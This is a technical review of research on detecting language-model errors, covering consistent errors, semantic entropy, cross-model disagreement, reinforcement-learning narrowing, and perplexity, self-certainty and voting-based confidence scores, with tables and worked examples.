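The study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the consistent share doubles from a quarter to a half even though the larger model makes half as many errors. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the much stronger ones in use now.

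Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on the two groups separately, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and both sets of questions:

| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
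| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows from the definition of a consistent error. If every consistent error has zero entropy, none can rank above a right answer, and each can tie only with right answers that also have zero entropy. The AUROC is then z/2, where z is the share of right answers with zero entropy, so it cannot exceed 0.5. The two values slightly above 0.5 probably arose because the detector drew its own samples, and some of those varied.

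The other rows are more informative because the definition of a consistent error doesn't force those detectors to fail. Perplexity ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of average log-probability, so the perplexity of a short answer also detected consistent errors poorly. Even the trained classifier did worse on these errors, which suggests that they resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

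In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found many confident errors in a larger commercial model. The study used 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The prompts for this model did not ask for a chain of thought. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, asking for one reduced the corresponding error rate from 39% to 28%. A few questions may also have faulty answer keys.

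Samples sometimes agreed because of an option's position more than its content. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content on only 56% of them. Shuffling the options between samples should therefore turn some consistent errors into disagreement, without requiring more samples.

### Asking a second model

Different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a classifier on the second model's activations, and averaged its score with the first classifier's. The last row of the table shows the improvement.

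Part of the gain probably comes just from the second model having learned more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the second model, the best weighting gave the first model's activations zero weight. The method also needs labelled answers and access to activations, so it lacks the main advantages of answer agreement, which needs neither.

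*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the models' text. It samples answers from five models of similar size and measures how similar in meaning one model's answers are to the answers from all five. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity. Subtracting the spread of that model's own answers leaves the part that comes from disagreement between models. If a model always gives the same answer and its average similarity to the pool is 0.4, its total uncertainty is 0.6, and all of it comes from disagreement between models. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement than right ones. Two samples from each of five models also separated right from wrong answers better than ten samples from one model.

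A version that needs less compute measures the second model's perplexity on the first model's answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) report a mean AUROC of 0.73 for this method on MMLU, against 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the first model's own perplexity did better on some trivia questions.

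A second model cannot expose an error that it shares. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 9.6% because that figure also counts questions that the second model got right, requires the same error in every sample, and comes from questions without answer options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures.

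Ding found the same overlap between GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement among them is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

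### How reinforcement learning narrows the answers

In the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the solutions with correct answers more probable and the others less probable. The training doesn't reward variety, so the model tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers.

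Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, drew 256 samples per mathematics problem from two small Qwen models before and after such training. The entropy of the final answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on problems the models had almost never solved. On the hard problems, the samples often converged on a wrong answer.

Their explanation is that easier problems determine nearly all the updates. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, a problem has no effect on the update if all of its sampled solutions are wrong. A model that solves a problem 4 times in 256 will produce eight wrong solutions in a row 88% of the time. Updates from easier problems can then make the rare right solution to the hard problem even rarer. Of the test problems that the smaller model had solved one to four times in 256, about 17% had no right solution after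 training.

This narrowing makes right answers more unanimous, and so easier to recognise, but it also makes the remaining wrong answers more unanimous. In the same experiment, the smaller model's accuracy on test problems rose after training from 60.6% to 74.2% for a single sample and from 72.0% to 80.8% for a majority vote. Voting removed 29% of single-sample errors before training and 26% after it, a small net loss in its effectiveness.

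Studies of training usually track a different quantity, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when entropy falls more steeply, output is less varied and calibration is worse. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the same fall can come from fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of valid solutions, and researchers cannot tell which from the average.

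In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) found limited variability in the answers of four reasoning models, including a commercial OpenAI model, and attributed it to reinforcement learning. Rewording the question or asking for verbalized confidence gave little or no improvement in accuracy and calibration over plain repeated sampling. Del and colleagues found verbalized confidence more useful, but they measured how well it ranked answers.

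Long reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers match more often, even without further training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the result. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match. For example, if six wrong answers split 4, 1 and 1, then 6 of the 15 possible pairs match, which gives 0.4.

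With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The rise was about as large on questions where both modes made at least two errors, so comparing harder questions with easier ones does not fully explain it. This supports the idea that long reasoning settles many differences within a sample and leaves errors that recur across samples.

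### Agreement among longer and shorter answers

The length of the reasoning behind a unanimous answer might help show whether to trust it. In *When is the consistent prediction likely to be a correct prediction?* (2024), Nguyen, Mekala and colleagues reported that agreement among longer responses was a better guide to correctness than agreement among shorter ones. They sampled Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2 70B without asking for step-by-step reasoning, and sorted the responses by length into ten groups, up to 100 tokens. The most common answer was about equally dominant in every group, but it was right much more often in the groups with longer responses.

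They attributed this to chain-of-thought reasoning, which longer texts contained more often. Many short texts stated an answer within the first ten tokens. For Mixtral on GSM8K, keeping only texts of more than 60 tokens raised the vote's accuracy from 38% to 50%. Explicitly asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 57%.

The finding has not held for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought in nearly every sample. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 samples per question from four such models. The gap was largest for a Llama model retrained by Nvidia, which got 63.4% of competition problems right when they took the shortest sample for each problem and 28.9% when they took the longest. Harder problems still needed longer reasoning on average, so the advantage of short chains applies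 when comparing samples for the same question.

In *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) list several possible reasons. A model may get stuck and repeat itself, a longer chain offers more chances for a mistake, and some training algorithms divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which encourages long wrong answers.

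It is less clear how to use chain length in a vote. Hassid and colleagues found that voting among only the three shortest chains usually beat voting among all of them, but Parascandolo and colleagues could reproduce this for only one of two models. They instead gave longer chains less weight, which raised average accuracy over plain voting in three sets of tests, from 57.1% to 58.9%, from 71.8% to 73.7%, and from 56.7% to 62.4%. The plain-vote figures in the first and third sets come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gain. Althoubi tried several ways to weight votes, including by length, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. In any case, reweighting cannot help when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

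### Why agreement still ranks answers

None of this makes agreement useless, because most models also make inconsistent errors. AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, so its overall value is a weighted average of the values for the two kinds of error:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{consistent}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

Here w is the share of errors that are consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. The overall AUROC is therefore about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors are consistent, and about 0.57 if three quarters are. A detector can rank answers well overall and still do no better than chance on consistent errors.

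Reasoning can also make consistent errors less of a problem by making errors rarer. In Althoubi's experiment, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning on. Agreement still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.94), though slightly better with reasoning off.

Ding found a positive correlation between agreement among samples and correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

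The usefulness of agreement as a threshold for accepting answers varied much more. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1-mini with a chain of thought was wrong on 42% of all questions and on 28% of those with at least 80% agreement among samples. For GPT-4.1 without a chain of thought, the same threshold reduced the error rate only from 52% to 48%.

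## Perplexity and answer agreement compared on the same samples

A user who draws several samples and records their token probabilities can compute answer agreement and perplexity from the same data. Either score can help choose between candidate answers to one question, or flag questions the model has probably answered wrong. Perplexity is clearly worse than voting at choosing an answer, but the difference is much smaller at flagging errors.

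### Estimation error and model error

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, treat both scores as estimates of confidence. They call one complete reasoning text, including its answer, a path. The ideal confidence c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and p̂ an estimate of p from n samples. The total error, p̂ − c, is the sum of p̂ − p, which depends on the samples, and p − c, which does not. If p̂ is correct on average, the cross term disappears when the sum is squared and averaged:

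$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p-c)^2\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p-p)^2\right]}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{model error}}$$

Estimation error comes from having few samples. Model error would remain even with unlimited samples, because the score is a poor predictor of whether an answer is correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.97, the model error for that answer is 0.97², or about 0.94.

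In a vote, each sample counts as 1 if it gives the answer, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The variance of one sample is p(1−p), and averaging n independent samples divides it by n, so the estimation error of a vote share is p(1−p)/n. For p = 0.1, the error is 0.009 with 10 samples and 0.00225 with 40.

A reasoning path's probability is the product of the token probabilities the model computed while writing it, so one sample of the path is enough to calculate it exactly, without counting how often the path appears. The estimate is wrong only when the path never appears, because Zhou and colleagues then assign it zero. If the path's true probability is p, this happens with probability (1−p)<sup>n</sup> after n samples, so the expected squared error is p²(1−p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 0.1, that is 0.0035 with 10 samples and 0.00015 with 40. Each extra sample multiplies this error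 by 0.9, whereas doubling the number of samples only halves the expected squared error of a vote share.

This estimate is too low on average, so the cross term does not disappear, and the estimation error becomes p(1−p)<sup>n</sup>(2c−p). For a wrong path this error is negative, because a path that never appears gets a confidence of zero, which is the correct value for a wrong path.

The fast convergence matters much less for real reasoning texts. If each token in a 400-token text has probability 0.95, the whole path has a probability of about one in a billion, and a user would need more than half a billion samples for an even chance of seeing it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage fades for very improbable paths. The user still knows the exact probability of every path already drawn.

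*Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested one to six samples per GSM8K question from InternLM2-Math-Plus, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Accuracy from choosing the path with the lowest perplexity was stable from three samples, while voting was still improving at six and reached a higher accuracy. A vote that counted identical reasoning texts instead of identical answers ended up the least accurate of the three. Voting on answers evidently does better because it groups different texts that reach the same answer.

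### Why the most probable path can give the wrong answer

Suppose a model has 24 possible reasoning paths of equal length for a question. Twenty lead to answer A, with probability 0.03 each, and four lead to answer B, with probability 0.10 each. Because the lengths are equal, the more probable paths have lower perplexity. If each path is ten tokens long, the perplexity is 1.42 for a path to A and 1.26 for a path to B. Choosing the path with the lowest perplexity therefore gives B, while voting over many samples converges on A, which receives about 60% of the votes.

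| Samples | Chance that voting gives A | Chance that the lowest perplexity gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Choosing the path with the lowest perplexity settles on an answer with far fewer samples than voting does, but the two methods settle on different answers. If A is right, choosing by perplexity is correct 60% of the time with one sample and only 8% of the time with five. If B is right, voting gets worse with more samples instead.

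Zhou and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, voting never has a larger model error than perplexity if no two wrong paths share an answer. When answer A is right, voting gives it a confidence of 0.60, so its error is (1 − 0.60)², or 0.16. Perplexity gives each path to A a confidence of 0.03, so its error is (1 − 0.03)², or 0.94.

The condition in the proof excludes the case where voting does worst. If A is wrong, its 20 paths share a wrong answer, so voting's confidence of 0.60 gives a squared error of 0.36, while the squared errors of the 20 separate paths add up to only 0.018. Grouping paths by answer helps when many of them reach the right answer, but hurts when many reach the same wrong one.

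### Combining path probabilities with a vote

Zhou and colleagues propose a method called reasoning-pruning perplexity consistency, which has two steps:

1. Fit two overlapping distributions to the path probabilities, one for probable paths and one for improbable paths. Remove the paths that more likely belong to the improbable group, but keep any path whose probability is above the mean.
2. For each answer, add up the probabilities of the distinct paths that remain, and choose the answer with the highest total.

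Without the pruning step, the totals in the example are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B once all 24 paths have appeared, the same as in an unlimited vote. With fewer samples, B has an advantage because each of its paths adds more and tends to appear earlier. On average, A's total overtakes B's only at about 35 samples, although a plain vote favours A from the start. Pruning could remove every path to A, since all are below the mean. The proof that pruning helps assumes a threshold equal to the model's probability of giving the right answer, which a user does not know. Whether the method works therefore depends on how often the more probable paths are right.

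The combined method usually helped a little in the experiments. The table below shows accuracies for the same InternLM model on MATH (competition problems), two other collections of hard mathematics problems, and AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. MATH used 64 samples per question and the others used 128. The last two columns show how many samples voting needed to reach its best accuracy and how many the combined method needed to match it.

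| Benchmark | Lowest perplexity | Voting | Combined method | Samples, voting | Samples, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.0% | 50.6% | 52.0% | 64 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 27.4% | 28.3% | 31.6% | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 6.0% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 128 | 48 |

The average gain over voting was 1.3 percentage points, and nearly two thirds of it came from MathOdyssey. For another model, DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the average gain was only 0.2 points. The reduction in samples is more impressive, but it seems to depend on pruning. Adding up probabilities without pruning halved the number of samples on MATH but did not reduce it on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench.

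Perplexity did worst in some tests, but with a smaller InternLM model on MathOdyssey it got 16.6% of the problems right, compared with 14.5% for voting and 16.4% for the combined method.

Perplexity was, however, poorly calibrated as a measure of confidence. Its expected calibration error averaged 73%, compared with 13% for the vote share and 12% for the combined method. On each benchmark, perplexity's accuracy and calibration error add up to between 94% and 96%, which is what a nearly constant confidence of about 0.95 would produce. That value is plausible for an average token probability but much higher than the tiny path probabilities in the theory. The theory and the experiments thus seem to use different versions of the score, and the proofs do not directly explain the measured results.

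### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, drew 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on level 4 of MATH, the second hardest of five levels. They compared the distributions of negative perplexity, where the minus sign makes higher values mean more confidence. Negative perplexity separated correct from incorrect answers poorly and gave high scores to responses that contained no answer. Many of those responses stopped early or repeated themselves, and repeated text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

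Their alternative, self-certainty, measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution is from treating all tokens as equally likely. For a text of N tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, where p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i,

$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{NV}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\left(V\,p_{ij}\right)$$

Self-certainty is zero if every token is always equally likely, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model writes one with probability 0.7. If the other three have probability 0.1 each, self-certainty at that position is 0.43. If they have probabilities 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is 1.32, but perplexity is the same. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally,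 so with a real vocabulary of many thousands, it mostly reflects how little probability the model gives to tokens it would almost never write.

On the MATH samples, self-certainty scores for correct and incorrect answers centred on different values, and responses without an answer scored low. Self-certainty also hardly varied with response length, while perplexity and the other measures that Kang and colleagues tested favoured longer responses.

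They then used each score to choose one response per question, and compared the accuracy with that of a vote over the same samples:

| Benchmark | Samples | Lowest perplexity | Highest self-certainty | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 20.4% | 20.9% | 22.5% |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 18.3% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| MATH | 8 | 53.3% | 54.6% | 58.6% |
| MATH | 64 | 52.0% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
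| GSM8K | 8 | 87.0% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| GSM8K | 64 | 87.8% | 88.9% | 91.0% |

On LiveBench-Math and MATH, selecting answers by perplexity became less accurate with more samples, as it does in the 24-path example when A is right. Missing answers do not explain the decline on LiveBench-Math, because the researchers excluded responses without an answer before selection. Selecting by self-certainty became more accurate with more samples but remained less accurate than voting.

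Kang and colleagues therefore combine self-certainty with voting. They rank the N responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank r (N − r + 1)<sup>k</sup> votes, where k sets how much the ranking matters. One of their examples has six responses to a word problem whose right answer is 64. The top-ranked response gives 12.5, the next two give 64, and the last three give 50. Self-certainty alone selects 12.5, and a plain vote selects 50. With k = 1, 64 wins with 9 votes, and the other two answers get 6 each.

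The average benefit was small. With 64 samples on MATH, the best setting tested raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%, while giving the ranking too much weight (k = 2) lowered it to 60.0%. Self-certainty is more useful when there are no matching answers to count. On a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 55.4% accuracy by choosing among 64 samples by self-certainty, compared with 52.1% for a single program written by always taking the most probable token.

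### Flagging errors after step-by-step reasoning

A score used to flag errors must be comparable across questions, whereas one used to choose an answer only has to be comparable across reasoning paths for the same question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests how well several scores flag errors and whether chain-of-thought prompting makes errors harder to flag. An output counts as a hallucination in the paper if it does not match the reference answer, so the labels measure correctness, not faithfulness.

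The first tests used multiple-choice questions, with the probability of the chosen option as the score. For Llama-3.1-8B and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, a chain of thought raised accuracy on all three benchmarks but lowered the score's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. Part of this drop may have occurred because reasoning corrected the errors that were easiest to detect. But the models also became more confident in the wrong answers that remained. On those questions, the chosen option often had a modest probability without a chain of thought and usually a high one with it.

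The main experiment covered four models, three prompts that ask for reasoning, three sets of factual questions and one set of news articles to summarise. Cheng and colleagues graded the outputs once by matching text and once by comparing meaning. They report that AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. Their detailed results omit verbalized confidence for one model and for the summaries, which leaves 726 combinations and raises the share to 61%. The last column below averages the changes for the simplest prompt, which tells the model to think step by step.

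| Detector | What it uses | Combinations where AUROC fell | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 | −0.044 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's verdict on whether other samples support the answer | 68 of 96 | −0.028 |
| Sharpness | Token probabilities adjusted by activations | 68 of 96 | −0.014 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 | −0.013 |
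| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 | −0.018 |
| Hidden score | Activations in one response | 53 of 96 | −0.002 |
| EigenScore | Spread of the samples' internal representations | 48 of 96 | −0.005 |
| Attention score | Attention patterns in one response | 41 of 96 | +0.004 |

Detectors that ask the model to judge itself lost the most. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a question about Walter Matthau's first film. With one of the reasoning prompts, the model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" for a wrong answer, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the right film in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

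Their explanation for why consistency methods held up better is that a chain of thought makes its own conclusion look probable, but another run may reach a different one. Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought lead to one film and 40% to another, and each makes its conclusion 98% probable. The answer's probability is then 0.98 in every sample, which doesn't reveal the 60–40 split. The advantage of consistency methods shrinks if reasoning also makes the same mistake recur across runs, as Althoubi found.

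The evidence for this robustness is weaker than the explanation suggests. The two consistency methods, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT-NLI, declined in fewer combinations than perplexity, but SelfCheckGPT-NLI declined more on average, and the attention score, which uses a single response, held up best. The average changes are also approximate. None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, even where the matching correlations change sign, so the researchers apparently reversed any score that pointed the wrong way. A detector that had started to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones would therefore still appear to work.

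Perplexity also did at least as well as the consistency methods in absolute terms. With the step-by-step prompt, its average AUROC on the factual questions was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for EigenScore and 0.61 for SelfCheckGPT-NLI. Neither consistency method counts matching final answers, so these figures do not show how well plain answer agreement would have done on the same questions.

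## Does perplexity respond to logic or to fluency?

Low perplexity goes with correct answers somewhat more often than chance, but that correlation doesn't show why. Sound reasoning may be easier to predict because each step follows from the last, or a model may just write more fluently about problems it can solve. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried to separate these explanations by damaging the links between reasoning steps and checking whether probability-based scores still picked correct answers as often.

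### Breaking the links between steps

Their test uses best-of-N selection, which draws N samples for a question, scores each one and returns the answer from the best-scoring sample. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.8 from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and two multiple-choice logic tests, LogiQA and AR-LSAT.

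They tested three scores. The first is log-likelihood, the average log-probability of the tokens, which is equivalent to perplexity for ranking samples. The second is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, not of its final answers, with lower values counted as more confident. The third is self-certainty, Kang and colleagues' measure of how far those probabilities are from uniform.

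The samples and their answers stayed the same throughout. Kim and Kim changed only how a program computed the scores, in five ways:

- It scored each step as if it came directly after the question, with no access to earlier steps. A harsher version hid the question too.
- It put the steps in random order before scoring them.
- It took the probabilities from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model too small to follow most of the reasoning.
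- It scored a paraphrase, for which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten each step separately.
- It cut off the end of the text.

If the scores depended on the logic connecting the steps, selection should get much worse. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers, averaged over the three scores and five benchmarks.

| Model | Intact | Steps shuffled | Scored by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
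| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.0% | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Average | 57.6% | 56.4% | 56.0% |

Shuffling reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for log-likelihood, 1.3 for self-certainty and 1.5 for entropy. Masking the earlier steps reduced the average accuracy of self-certainty from 38.7% to 37.3%, and masking the question as well reduced it to 36.6%. The masking figures are less trustworthy because they include an accuracy of 36% for Qwen on GSM8K, while the paper's full results list 97% for the same selection method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

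Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly capture local fluency and the model's general expectations about text, such as the usual format of an answer.

### How much the small losses prove

A small drop in accuracy is informative only if picking by score had been clearly more accurate than picking at random. Suppose picking one of the ten samples at random gives 56% accuracy and picking by score gives 58%. A drop to 57% looks negligible, but it removes half of the benefit.

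Qwen's results suggest that selecting answers by self-certainty had little benefit to begin with. Choosing the best of ten samples this way gave 97.6% on MATH-500 and 61.1% on GPQA Diamond. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 97.4% and 62.0% for the same model without selection. The sampling settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but a selection rule that adds almost no accuracy can't lose much when the text is damaged. The paraphrasing and truncation tests used only Qwen on MATH-500, where nearly every candidate is right.

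Llama has the opposite problem on GPQA Diamond, where its selected answers were right 21% to 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options.

For Llama and Phi, the test can better detect an effect of shuffling on the two mathematics benchmarks. Shuffling reduced both models' accuracy on these benchmarks with all three scores, by 3.6 points on average. The largest losses were on MATH-500, where Llama's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 46.2% with self-certainty and Phi's from 49.0% to 42.6% with log-likelihood. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the two models lost only 0.4 points on average. The overall average therefore understates the effect of shuffling on the mathematics benchmarks.

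The disruptions also differ in how much logic they remove. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve the meaning of each step, so a score that responded perfectly to logic shouldn't change much. Paraphrasing caused a drop of at most 0.2 points, which if anything suggests that the scores don't depend on exact wording. A small evaluator processes the argument less well but leaves it intact. Only masking and shuffling directly break the logical links.

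Even then, the test measures whether the selected answers are right, not whether the scores changed. Shuffling could make all ten candidates much less probable without changing their order. A more direct test would take one valid solution, make a copy with a single invalid step, and compare the two scores.

### Subtracting the fluency

Kim and Kim propose a "contrastive causality" score that tries to remove the contribution of fluency:

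$$R_{\text{causal}} = R - \alpha\hat{R}$$

R is an ordinary score such as self-certainty, and R̂ is the same score computed with the question and earlier steps hidden. They set α to 0.5. Suppose one sample scores 10 with its context and 9 without it, while another scores 9.5 and 6. Selecting by R alone would choose the first sample. The contrastive score is 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 for the first and 9.5 − 0.5 × 6 = 6.5 for the second, so selecting by it would choose the second, whose steps gain more from their context.

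The results do not support this idea, though it is reasonable. Kim and Kim's detailed results show the contrastive score behind self-certainty on all five benchmarks, with an average of 57.9% against 58.6%, although their discussion reports a slight improvement, from 38.7% to 39.1%. The contrastive score was also supposed to be more sensitive to broken links, but shuffling lowered its performance by 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 for self-certainty, and using the small evaluator lowered it by 1.8 points, compared with 2.3.

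### How easy tokens hide a doubtful step

Perplexity probably responds weakly to logic, because most tokens in a chain of thought are grammar, restatements of the question or routine algebra. In the sentence "multiplying 0.24 by 0.3 gives 0.072", only the choice of factors depends on earlier steps, and the factors take up few tokens. The rest can be predicted from the factors, so the sentence is almost as predictable alone as it is within the chain of thought.

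Two hypothetical solutions to the same problem are each 600 tokens long. Solution A includes a 12-token step where the choice of formula is uncertain, and each token in that step has probability 0.5. The other 588 tokens each have probability 0.97. Solution B has no uncertain step, but its wording is slightly less predictable than the rest of A, so every token has probability 0.955.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
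|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 1.045 | 1.047 |
| Highest perplexity of any 30 consecutive tokens | 1.34 | 1.05 |

The doubtful step raises A's perplexity only from 1.031 to 1.045. Choosing the lower perplexity therefore selects A, even though the model was close to 50/50 at the step that decides the answer. A score based on the worst 30 tokens selects B instead.

The dilution gets worse as the text gets longer. If a model never gives any token a probability below ε, one wrong token can add at most ln(1/ε)/N to the average negative log-probability of N tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for models that copy bit strings. If a model copies one sequence confidently enough at every length, there must be other inputs that it gets wrong with no visible effect on perplexity.

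A step the model is uncertain about may also be correct. A model can also apply the wrong formula while assigning every token a probability near 1, and no way of averaging those probabilities will reveal the error.

### Scores computed on part of the text

One response to dilution is to score only the least certain stretch. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, argue that averaging over the whole text can hide breakdowns at individual steps. At each position, they average the negative log-probabilities of the model's most probable next tokens. This "token confidence" is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the alternatives then have tiny probabilities. They average it over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and score the sample by its least confident window. They also tried averaging the lowest 10% of windows, and scoring only the beginning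 or the end of the text.

For each problem, they drew 512 samples from a pool of 4,096, kept the 10% with the highest scores and took a vote weighted by score. The table shows the average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The models are five open reasoning models, and the benchmarks are four mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond.

| Part of the text used for the score | Accuracy |
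|---|---|
| None (plain vote among all 512 samples) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Whole text | 83.9% |
| Least confident window of 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Least confident window of 1,024 tokens | 84.0% |
| Least confident window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Lowest 10% of 2,048-token windows | 84.0% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

The paper's best-known result is 99.9% on the 2025 AIME for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, obtained by scoring only the last 2,048 tokens. Scoring the whole text gave 97.9%, and a plain vote gave 97.0%.

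The evidence that local scores are better than a whole-text average is thin. The least confident window scores half a point higher on average, but all of that advantage comes from gpt-oss-120b on HMMT, another student competition, where the window reached 92.0% and the whole-text score 80.3%. Without that combination, both average 84.1%. For a small DeepSeek model on HMMT, the whole-text score did better, with 84.3% against 79.0%.

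The results for different window lengths are also hard to reconcile with the idea that perplexity detects a single bad step. In a window of 2,048 tokens, the 12-token step from the example would raise perplexity only from 1.031 to 1.035. Shorter windows dilute the step less, but they selected answers less accurately. Long windows mostly measure uncertainty sustained over many tokens, which may indicate that the whole problem is difficult for the model.

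Discarding 90% of the samples can also lower accuracy. Across 20 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, filtering samples by their least confident window beat the plain vote in 12 and did worse in 8, by up to 4.7 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model was most confident in a wrong answer.

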